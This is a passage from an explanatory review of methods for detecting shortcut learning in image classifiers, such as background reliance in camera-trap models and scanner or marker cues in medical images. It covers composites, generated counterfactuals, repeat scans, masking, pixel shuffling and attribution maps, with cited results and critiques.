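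*Improving the domain adaptation of camera trap image classifiers* used a factorial design to separate the effects of three factors, varied in combination: the balance between species, between day and night pictures, and between camera locations. Performance at new real locations improved significantly when the training data included composites spread equally over diverse locations, even though the species stayed unbalanced, which fits the idea that location was the problem.

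Better performance after such training is only indirect evidence that the original classifier relied on the background. Training produces a different classifier, which may have improved for another reason. Composites also add training examples and show animals in new positions, which could help even a classifier that had always ignored the scenery. In the Serengeti experiment, the second network's empty frames came from the test locations, so it could also have adapted to those locations. Using such frames is a sensible way to prepare for a known camera, where they are easy to get, but the result is weaker evidence about performance at cameras not yet installed.

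A lack of improvement would not show that the original classifier avoids shortcuts either, because the composites might have been too crude for the new one to learn from. Researchers would have to run the original classifier on the composites to find out what it relies on.

Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds and then tested it on several kinds of background. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across five test sets that contained the correct subject. On random backgrounds, it scored 17.3 percentage points higher than a network trained on the original images, though some of that gain may come from practice with subjects pasted onto new backgrounds. It was less accurate than that network on the original images.

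### Adding and removing devices in X-rays

Researchers can't cleanly cut a patient's lungs out of one X-ray and paste them into another, so they use an image generator to change one detail instead. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios et al., 2023) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images. The method partly covers an X-ray in noise, then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, a separate classifier that recognizes pacemakers steers the image toward having or lacking one. The method also computes a mask that confines the change to a small area.

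Weng and colleagues tested whether such edits can measure reliance. They trained disease classifiers on data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive cases also showed a suspicious object. They then added or removed the object in test images and recorded the average absolute change in the predicted probability.

| Diagnosis and object | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
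| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The change grew with the planted bias for all three objects, as it should, but it was not zero in the balanced data. The pacemaker edits changed the balanced classifier's predictions by 0.12 on average, though the increases and decreases nearly canceled out. A consistent shift toward disease when the object appears is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the size of the change alone.

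Editing an image can fail to reveal a shortcut, as happened with chest drains. The most biased classifier's AUC fell from 0.98 on similarly biased images to 0.65 on balanced ones, so it depended on something linked to the drain. Adding a drain raised its predicted probability of a collapsed lung by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The generator may have left traces of the drain, or the classifier may have used other signs of treatment that the edit did not change. A developer who tested only removal could have concluded that drains hardly mattered.

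Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, edited the view, which is the direction the X-rays passed through the patient (front to back or back to front). Front-to-back films, like portable ones, often come from patients too sick to stand. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using ten levels of deliberately introduced bias. At the highest level, 81% of back-to-front films and 0.6% of front-to-back films showed fluid.

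As the bias in the training images increased, the share of diagnoses that changed when the generator flipped the view rose from 11% to 47%. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 because the test images had the same bias. The main advantage of the edit over an internal test is that it can expose a shortcut even when every available test image is consistent with that shortcut.

The 11% is not purely a false-alarm rate, because the view was already a weak clue at the lowest bias level, where 17.9% of back-to-front films showed fluid compared with 9.9% of the others. Mirroring, shifting or slightly recoloring the images, which should not affect the diagnosis, changed the classifiers' answers at a rate that stayed flat as the bias increased. These control images never went through the generator, so they do not show how the classifiers react to its traces. But the same generator made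 the edits at every bias level, so its traces alone cannot easily explain a fourfold rise.

### When the edit changes the diagnosis

The test works only if an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, and generators do not always ensure this. They learn from real X-rays in which devices and diseases occur together, so an edit to one can change the other. After Xing and colleagues' generator switched the view, a separate classifier found the correct fluid status in 73% of films, compared with 81% after edits to the patient's apparent sex and 83% after edits to apparent age. The view edits therefore probably added or hid signs of fluid in some films, and a classifier being tested may have been right to change its diagnosis on those films.

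Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, had the same problem with a generator that adds a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray. Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited images to be realistic. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the edits for most other conditions, and in 92% of the edits meant to add fluid in the lung tissue. All four diagnostic models raised their scores for diseases the generator had not been asked to add. Some of that increase probably comes from the models using one disease as a shortcut for another, and some is a correct response to an unrequested enlarged heart. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the generator may make changes too subtle for human readers to see.

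An edit can also fail to make the intended change. When Xing and colleagues edited medical devices in a Brazilian dataset, a device classifier's output matched the intended result for only 73% of images. If the other 27% of edits failed, a diagnostic classifier that changed its diagnosis in half of the successful cases would appear to change it in only 36% of all cases.

In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier still reported a medical device after the generator had removed it. *PRISM* attributes this to the link between devices and fluid around the lungs in the training data, which led the classifier to take the fluid as a sign of a device, but leftover traces of the device could also explain the error. Retraining on generated images fixed it, though the retrained classifier may have learned to recognize that generator's images. Xing and colleagues guarded against this by using different generators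 for training and testing. Under the strongest bias they planted, training with view-flipped images cut the share of changed diagnoses from 59% to 12%.

### Why a scanner is hard to edit

A pacemaker occupies one part of an X-ray, whereas the scanner affects the sharpness, contrast, noise and compression of the whole image. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) points out that generated edits suit localized objects such as devices but are hard to adapt to scanner type. Confining the edit to a small masked area would leave most of the scanner's effect in place, just as covering the metal tokens in the NIH films would not have hidden which hospital they came from.

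Simple changes to the whole image do not turn one real scanner's image into another's. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested pathology foundation models on 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsy slides under eight conditions, including grayscale, added noise and altered stain colors. Applying all the changes together generally lowered accuracy, but that is weak evidence of reliance on a scanner, because removing color or adding noise also removes information about the tissue. The paper also cites a study of 20 models in which correcting both the stain colors and the models' features failed to eliminate the loss of performance between medical centers. The centers must have differed in ways those corrections did not capture.

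Another approach edits a model's internal features. For images of blood cells, *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) finds the three directions in which average features differ most between scanners, removes them, and retrains a simple classifier on images from the original scanner. The average macro-F1 on other scanners rose by 0.063, with no loss on the original one. One general-purpose model gained 0.145, while a biomedical model gained almost nothing. Because the classifier was retrained, the improvement is indirect evidence of a shortcut, like the gains from training on pasted animals.

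### The same slide on several scanners

Pathologists can avoid editing images by running the same glass slide of stained tissue through several scanners. The tissue and its diagnosis stay the same, and only the scanner differs. The repeat scans include each scanner's real effects on the image, even those nobody has identified.

The images still need aligning, because scanners place and magnify slides slightly differently. For *SCORPION* (2025), researchers scanned 48 slides on five machines, used software to match landmarks between the scans, and cut ten matching regions from each slide. This gave 480 sets of five patches, with each set showing the same tissue.

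In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines. They trained classifiers on features from five foundation models to predict whether a tumor had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of treatment. For each of 224 test specimens, they divided the standard deviation of its six scores by the absolute value of their mean, then averaged the results. The average would be 0 for a classifier whose scores did not change with the scanner.

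For each of the five models, the standard deviation of a specimen's score was between 0.32 and 0.45. The scores are log-odds, so if a specimen has an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the probability of a mutation is 65% at one standard deviation below the average and 80% at one above. Scanning at two magnifications on a single machine gave much less variation, between 0.12 and 0.17, though variation across two scans is not directly comparable with variation across six.

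Dividing by the mean gives borderline specimens a lot of weight. If each specimen's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, a specimen with a mean of 1 contributes 0.4, and one with a mean of 0.1 contributes 4. A few borderline specimens could therefore dominate the result. Knowing how often the diagnosis changed would help.

Other repeat scans produced much more stable results. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) scanned 339 biopsy slides from the Kurdistan region of Iraq on three machines, including a low-cost compact one. They used three models trained on Scandinavian slides to grade the cancer and measured agreement with weighted kappa. This score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

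Changing the scanner affected the grade less than changing the pathologist did. Agreement (kappa) between scanners was above 0.90 for every model and pair of scanners, while agreement between pathologists averaged 0.80. Kappa tends to be high when a test set mixes healthy and cancerous tissue, as this one did, so the grades of the cancers alone may have been less stable.

The EGFR results may differ because the task is harder. The prostate models separated cancer from healthy tissue with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97, while the EGFR classifiers reached only 0.73 to 0.82. When the evidence in the tissue is weak, a small scanner effect can more easily change the prediction.

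Comparing each slide's scores across scanners reveals shifts that can leave the AUC stable. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, compared 14 models on 384 breast cancer slides scanned on five devices. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a similar comparison in which the AUC stayed largely stable but calibration shifted with the scanner. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

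A model's scores may change with the scanner because the model has learned a location-bound shortcut, or because an unfamiliar machine blurs a detail that the model needs. If it has learned a shortcut, its scores should move toward the diagnosis that was more common on that scanner in training. Checking the direction of the change against the training records would help separate the two explanations, but only if those records show which scanner produced each image.

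Repeat scans also leave the stain unchanged, so a model that recognizes a hospital by its staining could still pass this test. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the PLISM dataset as covering seven scanners and 13 staining conditions. The dataset uses consecutive slices of tissue, because a laboratory cannot easily stain one slice 13 ways. Neighboring slices look very similar but are not identical, so the subject changes slightly.

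Repeat scans of people are harder still. A patient breathes and moves between scans, and every extra X-ray or CT scan adds radiation.

### Bad composites and unsuspected cues

Pasting errors cancel in the background gap only if they affect both test sets equally. Camera-trap images can easily break this condition. A deer photographed in infrared blends into another infrared frame from the same camera but looks wrong in a daylight frame from a different one. The classifier may then fail because the lighting doesn't match, and the gap will look like reliance on location. Testers can reduce the problem by matching day with day and night with night, and by pasting the animal into a frame from a different camera in both sets.

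Poor outlines usually make the test underestimate the classifier's reliance on the background. If a strip of the original grass stays attached to the deer, the classifier still gets some information about the original camera. The Serengeti team rejected almost a third of its automatic cutouts, even after a program had removed those that showed too little of the animal. Cutting inside the outline removes the grass but may also remove ears and tails.

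Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, changed the background without cutting out the subject. They used one program to find part of a scene, such as the road, and another to change its texture, for example to snow. The vehicle keeps its position, size and shadow. They counted errors only on images that the classifier had got right before the edit, since the edit could not have caused the other errors. This method can show whether a change of season affects the classifier, but it cannot reproduce the view from another camera.

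The tester also has to decide what to change. Replacing a whole background requires little guesswork because it tests every rock and tree at once, but it does not show which of them the classifier used. Editing an X-ray requires suspecting a specific feature first. Weng and colleagues, for example, needed images labeled for pacemakers before they could train the classifier that guided the edits. A marker printed on a film is easy to swap once someone suspects it, but nobody had suspected the reversed black and white in Mount Sinai's emergency films, and a developer who edited only pacemakers and drains would have missed it.

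## Removing the subject and measuring what accuracy remains

A tester who has no particular feature in mind can remove the subject instead, which requires knowing only where the animal or organ is. If the model can still predict the label without the subject, it must be using something else.

This test has two versions. A tester can run the finished model on images without the subject to see whether that model uses clues outside the subject. A researcher can also train a new model on such images to see whether the data contain any such clues. The new model may find a clue that the original ignored because the subject was easier to use.

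| Result | Finished model | New model trained without the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Well above chance | This model can predict the label without the subject | The images contain a clue outside the subject, which the original model may or may not use |
| Near chance | Weak evidence of safety, since the strange images may have confused the model | The images probably contain no such clue, at least for that kind of network |

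Even a high score from the finished model doesn't show how much it relies on the background when the subject is visible, because it might use the background only when it can't find an animal. The background gap avoids this problem because the subject stays in the picture.

### Chimpanzee videos paired with empty ones

*The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025) uses footage recorded without animals instead of erasing them. The dataset has 5,070 pairs of 15-second videos from 389 camera locations in 14 African national parks. One video in each pair shows a chimpanzee, and the other is the empty video that the same camera recorded closest in time, usually within an hour.

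The task is to label the chimpanzee's behavior using 14 classes. The team trained some networks on the chimpanzee videos and others on the empty videos, giving each empty video the labels of its paired chimpanzee video. They tested all the networks on chimpanzee videos. The training and test videos came from the same cameras in one data split and from different cameras in the other. The table gives mean average precision out of 100 for two kinds of network.

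| Training material | Cameras seen in training | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Label frequencies only, no video | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| Empty videos, 3D ResNet-50 | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| Chimpanzee videos, 3D ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 30.9 |
| Empty videos, MViT-V2 | 32.7 | 24.0 |
| Chimpanzee videos, MViT-V2 | 51.5 | 35.3 |

Anyone can get 15 points without watching a video. The ResNet trained on empty videos scored 17.0 points above that floor at familiar cameras and 6.5 above it at new ones. At familiar cameras, its total score was 64% of the score of the ResNet trained on chimpanzees, and at new cameras it was 69%. Because this ratio, which Brookes and colleagues also use, includes the 15 points in both scores, it makes the background seem to matter just as much at new cameras.

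The 10.5 points that disappeared were probably due to location-bound clues, but the figure is rough because the two splits contain different videos. The other 6.5 points came from clues shared across locations, such as trees for climbing and termite mounds for feeding. Both figures may be too low because these networks had never seen a chimpanzee before the test.

These results describe the data but do not show that a network trained on chimpanzee videos uses the scenery. One result suggests that such a network leaves some of the information unused. When the team combined the features of the two ResNets, the score at new cameras rose from 30.9 to 39.2. But the combined network also received the matching empty video during the test, which may simply have helped it separate the chimpanzee from the forest.

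### Comparing guesses on empty frames with a camera's history

A tester can check a finished species classifier with empty frames. If the classifier has learned a location-bound shortcut, its guesses on a camera's empty frames should resemble the animals that the camera usually photographs. The check has four steps:

1. Use the training labels to find the most common species at each training camera.
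2. Run the classifier on empty frames from those cameras that it did not see in training. If "empty" is one of its labels, ignore that label and record the highest-scoring species.
3. Count how often the guess matches the camera's most common species.
4. Swap the cameras' histories and count again.

The last step is necessary because a classifier that guesses "deer" whenever it is unsure will match the history of every camera that mostly photographs deer. Suppose the classifier is given 100 empty frames from the invented water hole, where deer are common, and 100 from the ridge, where coyotes are common. It guesses deer in 90 of the water hole frames and 70 of the ridge frames, and coyote in the rest. Its guesses match the correct histories in 120 of the 200 frames (60%) and the swapped histories in 80 (40%), whereas a classifier that ignored the place would match both equally often.

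With only two cameras, a coincidence could produce the same result. If a rock in one camera's view looks like a deer, the classifier may guess deer thousands of times without having learned anything about the location. The tester therefore needs many cameras and should count each camera as one observation. Someone should also check the empty frames for a tail or leg that the labelers missed.

Many wildlife systems need a modified version of the check because a separate detector chooses the crops that the classifier labels. For example, the 848 animal labels that Fergus's DeepFaune-UK put on empty frames began as false detections by MegaDetector. Testing the classifier itself would require giving it crops of plain background.

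A classifier trained on empty frames can also pass by memorizing the empty view, predicting "empty" when the view is familiar and treating any change as an animal. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) describes a test for this that pastes birds into empty frames the classifier had labeled correctly. The birds go where animals usually appeared at those sites.

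### Jaguars painted out of their photographs

A tester who has no empty frame from the same place has to remove the animal from the photograph. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues did this in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) for models that identify individual jaguars by their coats. Given one photograph, a model must find others of the same jaguar among 371 test images from the Brazilian Pantanal. The researchers ran each model on the jaguar alone, and then on the background alone, after an image generator had filled the gap with vegetation. The background-only score divided by the jaguar-only score measures how much the model can do without the jaguar.

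| Model | Jaguar only | Jaguar painted out | Ratio | Ratio with a black hole instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DINOv3-ViT | 0.296 | 0.228 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.205 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 0.278 | 1.17 | 1.27 |

I-JEPA matched the background better than it matched the jaguar. The last column shows the results when the tester blacks out the animal without filling the gap. The jaguar-shaped hole still shows the animal's pose and size, and the ratio rose for 14 of the 16 models. The ranking hardly changed across a larger set of 102 models, so a crude mask may be good enough for comparing models but not for measuring how much they rely on the background.

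The ratio can mislead when models differ in skill. DINOv3-ViT scored higher than ResNet-50 on the background alone, but its ratio is lower because it was also better at recognizing jaguars, so it makes sense to report both scores. The team used these four models without training them on the jaguar photographs, so the results show that their general features respond to scenery, not that they memorized where each jaguar lives. When the team trained MiewID-MSv2 further on cut-out jaguars, its ratio fell to 0.31.

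### X-rays without lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took their COVID X-rays from one collection and their other X-rays from elsewhere, so knowing an image's collection was enough to know its label. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, placed a black square over the center of each image. The largest square was 300 pixels wide on an image whose shorter side was 360, and it hid most of the lungs. They trained a network to identify which of four collections an image came from. For every pair of collections, the AUC was at least 0.92, and for some it was 0.999.

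They also trained networks to separate masked COVID images from the rest, and took the non-COVID test images from a collection left out of training. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68, so the clues outside the lungs had worked mainly for the collections used in training.

Images can contain such clues even when datasets are not pooled. Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, trained networks to detect pneumonia within one dataset at a time while removing more and more of the lungs from the images. With the lungs gone, the AUC was still about 0.88 on PadChest (from a single Spanish hospital), 0.79 on a set of NIH films, and 0.74 on CheXpert.

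In the opposite test on CheXpert, the researchers started with the lungs alone and gradually added the background, but the AUC did not rise. If the clue had been a marker at the edge of the image, adding the edge should have raised it. They concluded that the clue was present both inside and outside the lungs. A scanner's contrast or noise would fit that description, and so would some signs of serious illness.

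Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran both versions of the test on PadChest. They trained networks to detect five findings, using complete X-rays, X-rays without lungs or lungs alone, and tested each network on all three kinds of image. Networks trained and tested with a box over the lungs had their lowest AUC, 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so those facts alone probably do not explain the result.

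For all five findings, the networks trained on complete X-rays also did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, they scored near or below chance on three of the five. This comparison may make the networks look worse than they are, because an exact outline of the lungs leaves out the heart, which a doctor needs to see to diagnose an enlarged heart, and may leave out the edges where fluid collects. When the researchers kept everything in a box around the lungs, the scores rose considerably.

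Sourget and colleagues showed some of the masked films to a radiology resident to check whether they still contained legitimate evidence. Films without lungs contained 35 cases of the five findings, and the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks mostly used something a doctor would not recognize, though the check was small, with one resident and a few dozen cases.

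The clues also seemed to be specific to the hospital. Networks trained with a box over the lungs scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on complete NIH films. Part of that loss may have occurred because their training images never showed the lungs.

### Errors caused by the mask

The mask can introduce a new clue. Pneumonia blurs the border of the lungs, so a program that traces the lungs may draw a different outline for sick patients, and a network could then diagnose pneumonia from the shape of the mask. To check for this, Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues repeated their PadChest test with rectangular masks. The results barely changed, so the outline was not the main clue. But a rectangle fitted to each patient's lungs still shows lung size, so a box of the same size for everyone would be safer.

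Masks cause a different problem for a finished model, which was trained on photographs without holes. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that blacking out pixels can bias the test. In one of its examples, reproduced in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm with scattered squares missing as a crossword puzzle. A transformer, a newer kind of network, either kept its original answer or gave a reasonable alternative.

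This sort of confusion is more likely to hide a shortcut than to produce false evidence of one, provided that every image has the same mask. An identical black box doesn't help a network distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, so an AUC well above 0.5 has to come from the rest of the image. An AUC near 0.5 could mean that the rest of the image is uninformative, or only that the box made the network's output meaningless.

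### A shortcut inside the subject

Removing the subject cannot expose a shortcut that is removed with it. Sourget and colleagues also tested networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and especially at how much of the disc its central hollow, called the cup, takes up. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a box covered it. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78. The useful information thus seemed to be in the region doctors examine, as one would hope.

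The researchers then changed the size of the visible area for one diagnosis but not the other. Even the smallest enlargement they tried raised the disc-only network's AUC to 1.0. The network was evidently responding to the apparent size of the disc, which varies between populations and is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

### Shuffling pixels to predict external AUC

A mask requires someone to decide which part of the image matters. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, avoided that decision by scrambling the whole image. They also used the result to predict how a model would do at another hospital, without any data from that hospital. Their method works as follows:

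1. Train a model in the ordinary way and measure its AUC on the internal test. Call this the source AUC.
2. Move the pixels of each image to random positions, with a new arrangement each time the image comes up in training. The anatomy disappears, but the image keeps the same number of dark and bright pixels.
3. Train the same kind of model from scratch on the shuffled images and test it on shuffled images. Call this the shuffled AUC.
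4. Estimate the external AUC:

external AUC ≈ source AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

The reasoning is that anything a model can learn from shuffled pixels must be an acquisition artifact, such as a scanner's contrast, and will not work elsewhere. A shuffled AUC of 0.5 would mean there was nothing to learn, and the formula would leave the source AUC unchanged.

For MIMIC-CXR, the chest X-rays from Boston, the source AUC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUC was 0.63. The formula gives 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, or 0.73 with unrounded inputs. The model's actual AUC on CheXpert was 0.73.

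Ong Ly and colleagues made 11 such comparisons, using X-rays, CT scans, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), lung sounds and written discharge summaries. The table shows seven of these comparisons and the published averages.

| Training data | External data | Source | Shuffled | Estimate | True external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
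| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Electrocardiograms | A Russian hospital | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Average of all datasets | | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

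The row for the two pooled datasets fits the pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues. Adding the NIH films raised the shuffled AUC from 0.63 to 0.68, and the true AUC on CheXpert fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The NIH films came from another hospital, so adding them gave the network another difference between hospitals to use.

In most comparisons, the estimate was closer to the true AUC than the source AUC was, but not for the models trained on CheXpert. Their source AUC of 0.79 was only 0.02 to 0.03 too high, while the estimate was 0.04 to 0.05 too low. The electrocardiogram estimate was much further off, predicting performance barely better than guessing when the true AUC was 0.70.

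Across the 11 comparisons, the formula's estimate had a mean absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the source AUC. That is a large improvement, but the true values all lay between 0.58 and 0.77, so guessing 0.70 every time would have given an error of only 0.06. That guess benefits from hindsight, and without the electrocardiograms the formula does better, with an error of 0.03 against 0.06 for the guess. Still, 11 comparisons are too few to show that the formula can distinguish models that will generalize well from those that won't.

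### Do the skills subtract?

The formula treats the source AUC as the sum of a real skill and a shortcut skill. AUCs don't generally add up this way. Suppose the evidence from the subject and the evidence from the shortcut are independent, both follow bell curves of equal width for sick and healthy patients, and the model combines them as well as possible. Let z(AUC) be the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, so z(0.5) = 0. Then the squares add:

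z(source)² = z(subject)² + z(shortcut)²

For MIMIC-CXR, z is 1.04 for the source AUC and 0.33 for the shuffled AUC. The subject's share is √(1.04² − 0.33²) ≈ 0.98, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.84. Under these assumptions, losing the shortcut would lower the model's AUC by one point rather than twelve.

The true external AUC was 0.73, so something besides losing the shortcut lowered it. The squared formula assumes that the model ignores the shortcut once it is gone. At a real hospital, the model keeps responding to contrast and noise that now mean something different, so its scores move in the wrong direction for some patients. The labels and patients also differ. Simple subtraction removes much more than the shortcut's contribution, and it may come close to the true AUC only for that reason.

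The squared formula gives 0.70 for the electrocardiograms, which matches the true value, but 0.98 for the COVID X-rays, where the true value was 0.64. Neither rule works everywhere, because the loss depends on how the next hospital differs from the first, which no one can calculate from the first hospital's data.

### Does brightness carry no disease information?

The method also works only if shuffling removes all useful evidence. Fluid and pneumonia make parts of the lungs whiter, so the ratio of dark to bright pixels, which shuffling preserves, contains some real evidence. Ong Ly and colleagues argue that this ratio should not decide a diagnosis, because it also changes with the scanner and the field of view.

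Shuffled electrocardiograms probably retain more real evidence. One of the two diagnoses in that comparison was hypertrophy, an overgrowth of heart muscle that often produces taller waves. Shuffling the time points destroys the rhythm but keeps every voltage, so the tall peaks remain and the formula subtracts real evidence as if it were an artifact.

Ong Ly and colleagues checked the assumption by testing the shuffled models on shuffled images from the external hospitals. The average AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. Electrocardiograms scored highest, at 0.60, which fits the idea that some of their evidence was real. The low average supports the method less than it appears to, because a different scanner can also obscure a real signal. If every film from the new hospital is brighter, for example, whiter lungs no longer stand out.

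Some of the accuracy that carries over may come from a shared shortcut. The researchers give the example of obesity, which raises the risk of an enlarged heart and also changes the brightness of an X-ray. A model could use brightness to predict an enlarged heart at many hospitals, then fail in a population where obesity is rare.

The estimate can also be too high, because shuffling destroys any shortcut that depends on shape or position. For example, if two hospitals' film markers have different letters but the same amount of white, shuffling makes them indistinguishable, although an ordinary network could easily tell them apart. For such cases, Ong Ly and colleagues suggest using the same formula with masked images instead of shuffled ones. Masking the lungs would leave the markers legible, but the mask would also have to cover the heart and the edges of the chest, or the formula would again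 subtract accuracy that comes from real signs of disease.

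## Attribution maps as a check for shortcuts

An attribution map marks which pixels most influenced a model's output. It needs only a finished model and one image, whereas masking and shuffling require a researcher to alter many images and often to train a new model. The maps are quick to make and seem easy to read, since a bright patch on the animal looks reassuring and one on the hillside looks like a shortcut.

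### How the main maps work

Let F(x) be the model's score for one label, such as "coyote", on image x. The simplest map, the input gradient, measures how fast the score changes when a single pixel changes slightly:

attribution of pixel i = | ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ |

A gradient map can miss a feature whose effect has leveled off. Suppose brightening a film marker raises the pneumonia score only until the marker reaches half its brightness in the image. The gradient at the marker is then zero, even though removing the marker would lower the score.

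Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image b, usually all black, to the real image:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dt

The attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(b), the whole change in score. But with a black baseline, the first factor is zero for every black pixel, so a black film border never receives any attribution, however much the model relies on it.

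Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of a network instead of on the pixels. That layer contains a stack of small grids A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which records where in the image one learned feature appears. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by its average effect on the score and adds the results:

map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …), where wₖ is the average of ∂F/∂Aₖ over all positions

Software then stretches the map to the size of the image and displays it in color. For a ResNet-50 with 224 × 224 pixel images, the original map has only 7 × 7 cells, so a small marker shares a cell with whatever lies next to it. Taking the maximum with zero also discards evidence against the label. If a network has learned that coyotes never appear at a certain camera, that camera's background lowers the coyote score, but the coyote map will not show this effect.

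### From a picture to an audit

An auditor can start by measuring the share of attribution that falls inside a box or outline around the subject. They should compare it with the share of the image that the subject fills, because even a random map puts about 40% of its attribution on a coyote that fills 40% of the frame. The auditor can then look for bright spots outside the subject, especially ones that recur.

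Thousands of maps are too many to inspect one at a time, but averaging them can hide a shortcut. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) gives the example of a watermark that appears in a different position in each photograph, so the average map doesn't reveal it. Averaging should work better for maps from a single fixed camera, where it should preserve a rock that the classifier uses and blur the animals that move past it.

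Another approach sorts the maps into groups that look alike. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes one such method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, which was used to find that a classifier recognized horses by photographers' watermarks. A later version groups images by the internal features that influenced the prediction instead of by position in the image, which should help with markers that move. In both versions, a person has to decide what the images in an unusual group have in common.

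An attribution map can also look sensible but misrepresent the model. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a plausible map, which matches what an expert expects, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model used. It recommends testing faithfulness rather than judging a map by its appearance.

*BarkNet-Lite* (2026) applied two such tests to a classifier that identifies trees in Bangladesh from bark photographs clustered by site. Its maps highlighted the bark and not the background. The first test deleted pixels in order of their Grad-CAM attribution and tracked the classifier's confidence, which should fall quickly if the map has found the important pixels. The deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.298, compared with 0.342 for a random control. *BarkNet-Lite* attributes this modest difference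 to evidence spread across the whole trunk. The second test replaced the weights in the network's last layers with random numbers. The maps became almost uniform, so they had depended on what the network learned and not just on edges in the photograph.

### Palms, vegetation and one camera's background

*Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife* (Miao, Gaynor and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on camera-trap pictures of 20 species from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. The network reached 87.5% accuracy in an internal test on a random tenth of the 111,467 images. For single images, a sharper version of Grad-CAM mostly marked parts of the animal, such as a baboon's face and tail. In an informal comparison, these features overlapped substantially with the ones the researchers used to identify the animals.

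A second analysis of the same network revealed background cues. For each species, Miao and colleagues found the five neurons in the last convolutional layer whose responses carried the most information about that species, then looked at the image patches that activated them most. The top neuron for porcupines responded to palm plants, which appeared in most of the training pictures of porcupines. One of the top five for reedbuck, an antelope, responded repeatedly to almost the same patch of background, because a single camera had taken many of the reedbuck pictures. The network identified reedbuck correctly 54.3% of the time, its worst result for any species.

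The palm is a good candidate for a shortcut, but the analysis does not prove that the network relied on it, because a neuron can carry information about a species without strongly affecting the final label. Painting out the palms and leaving the porcupines would show whether the network relied on the palms.

Grad-CAM has also highlighted scenery when wildlife models failed in a new place. In *Animal Localization in Camera-Trap Images with Complex Backgrounds*, Singh, Lindshield and colleagues tested models trained on the Serengeti pictures or on the 2018 dataset from the American Southwest. On pictures from two cameras in Senegal, the models did poorly and the maps highlighted dense vegetation instead of the animals. That helps explain the failure, but it is weak evidence of a location-bound shortcut. This vegetation and many of the animals were absent from the training data, so the models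 may simply have detected no familiar features.

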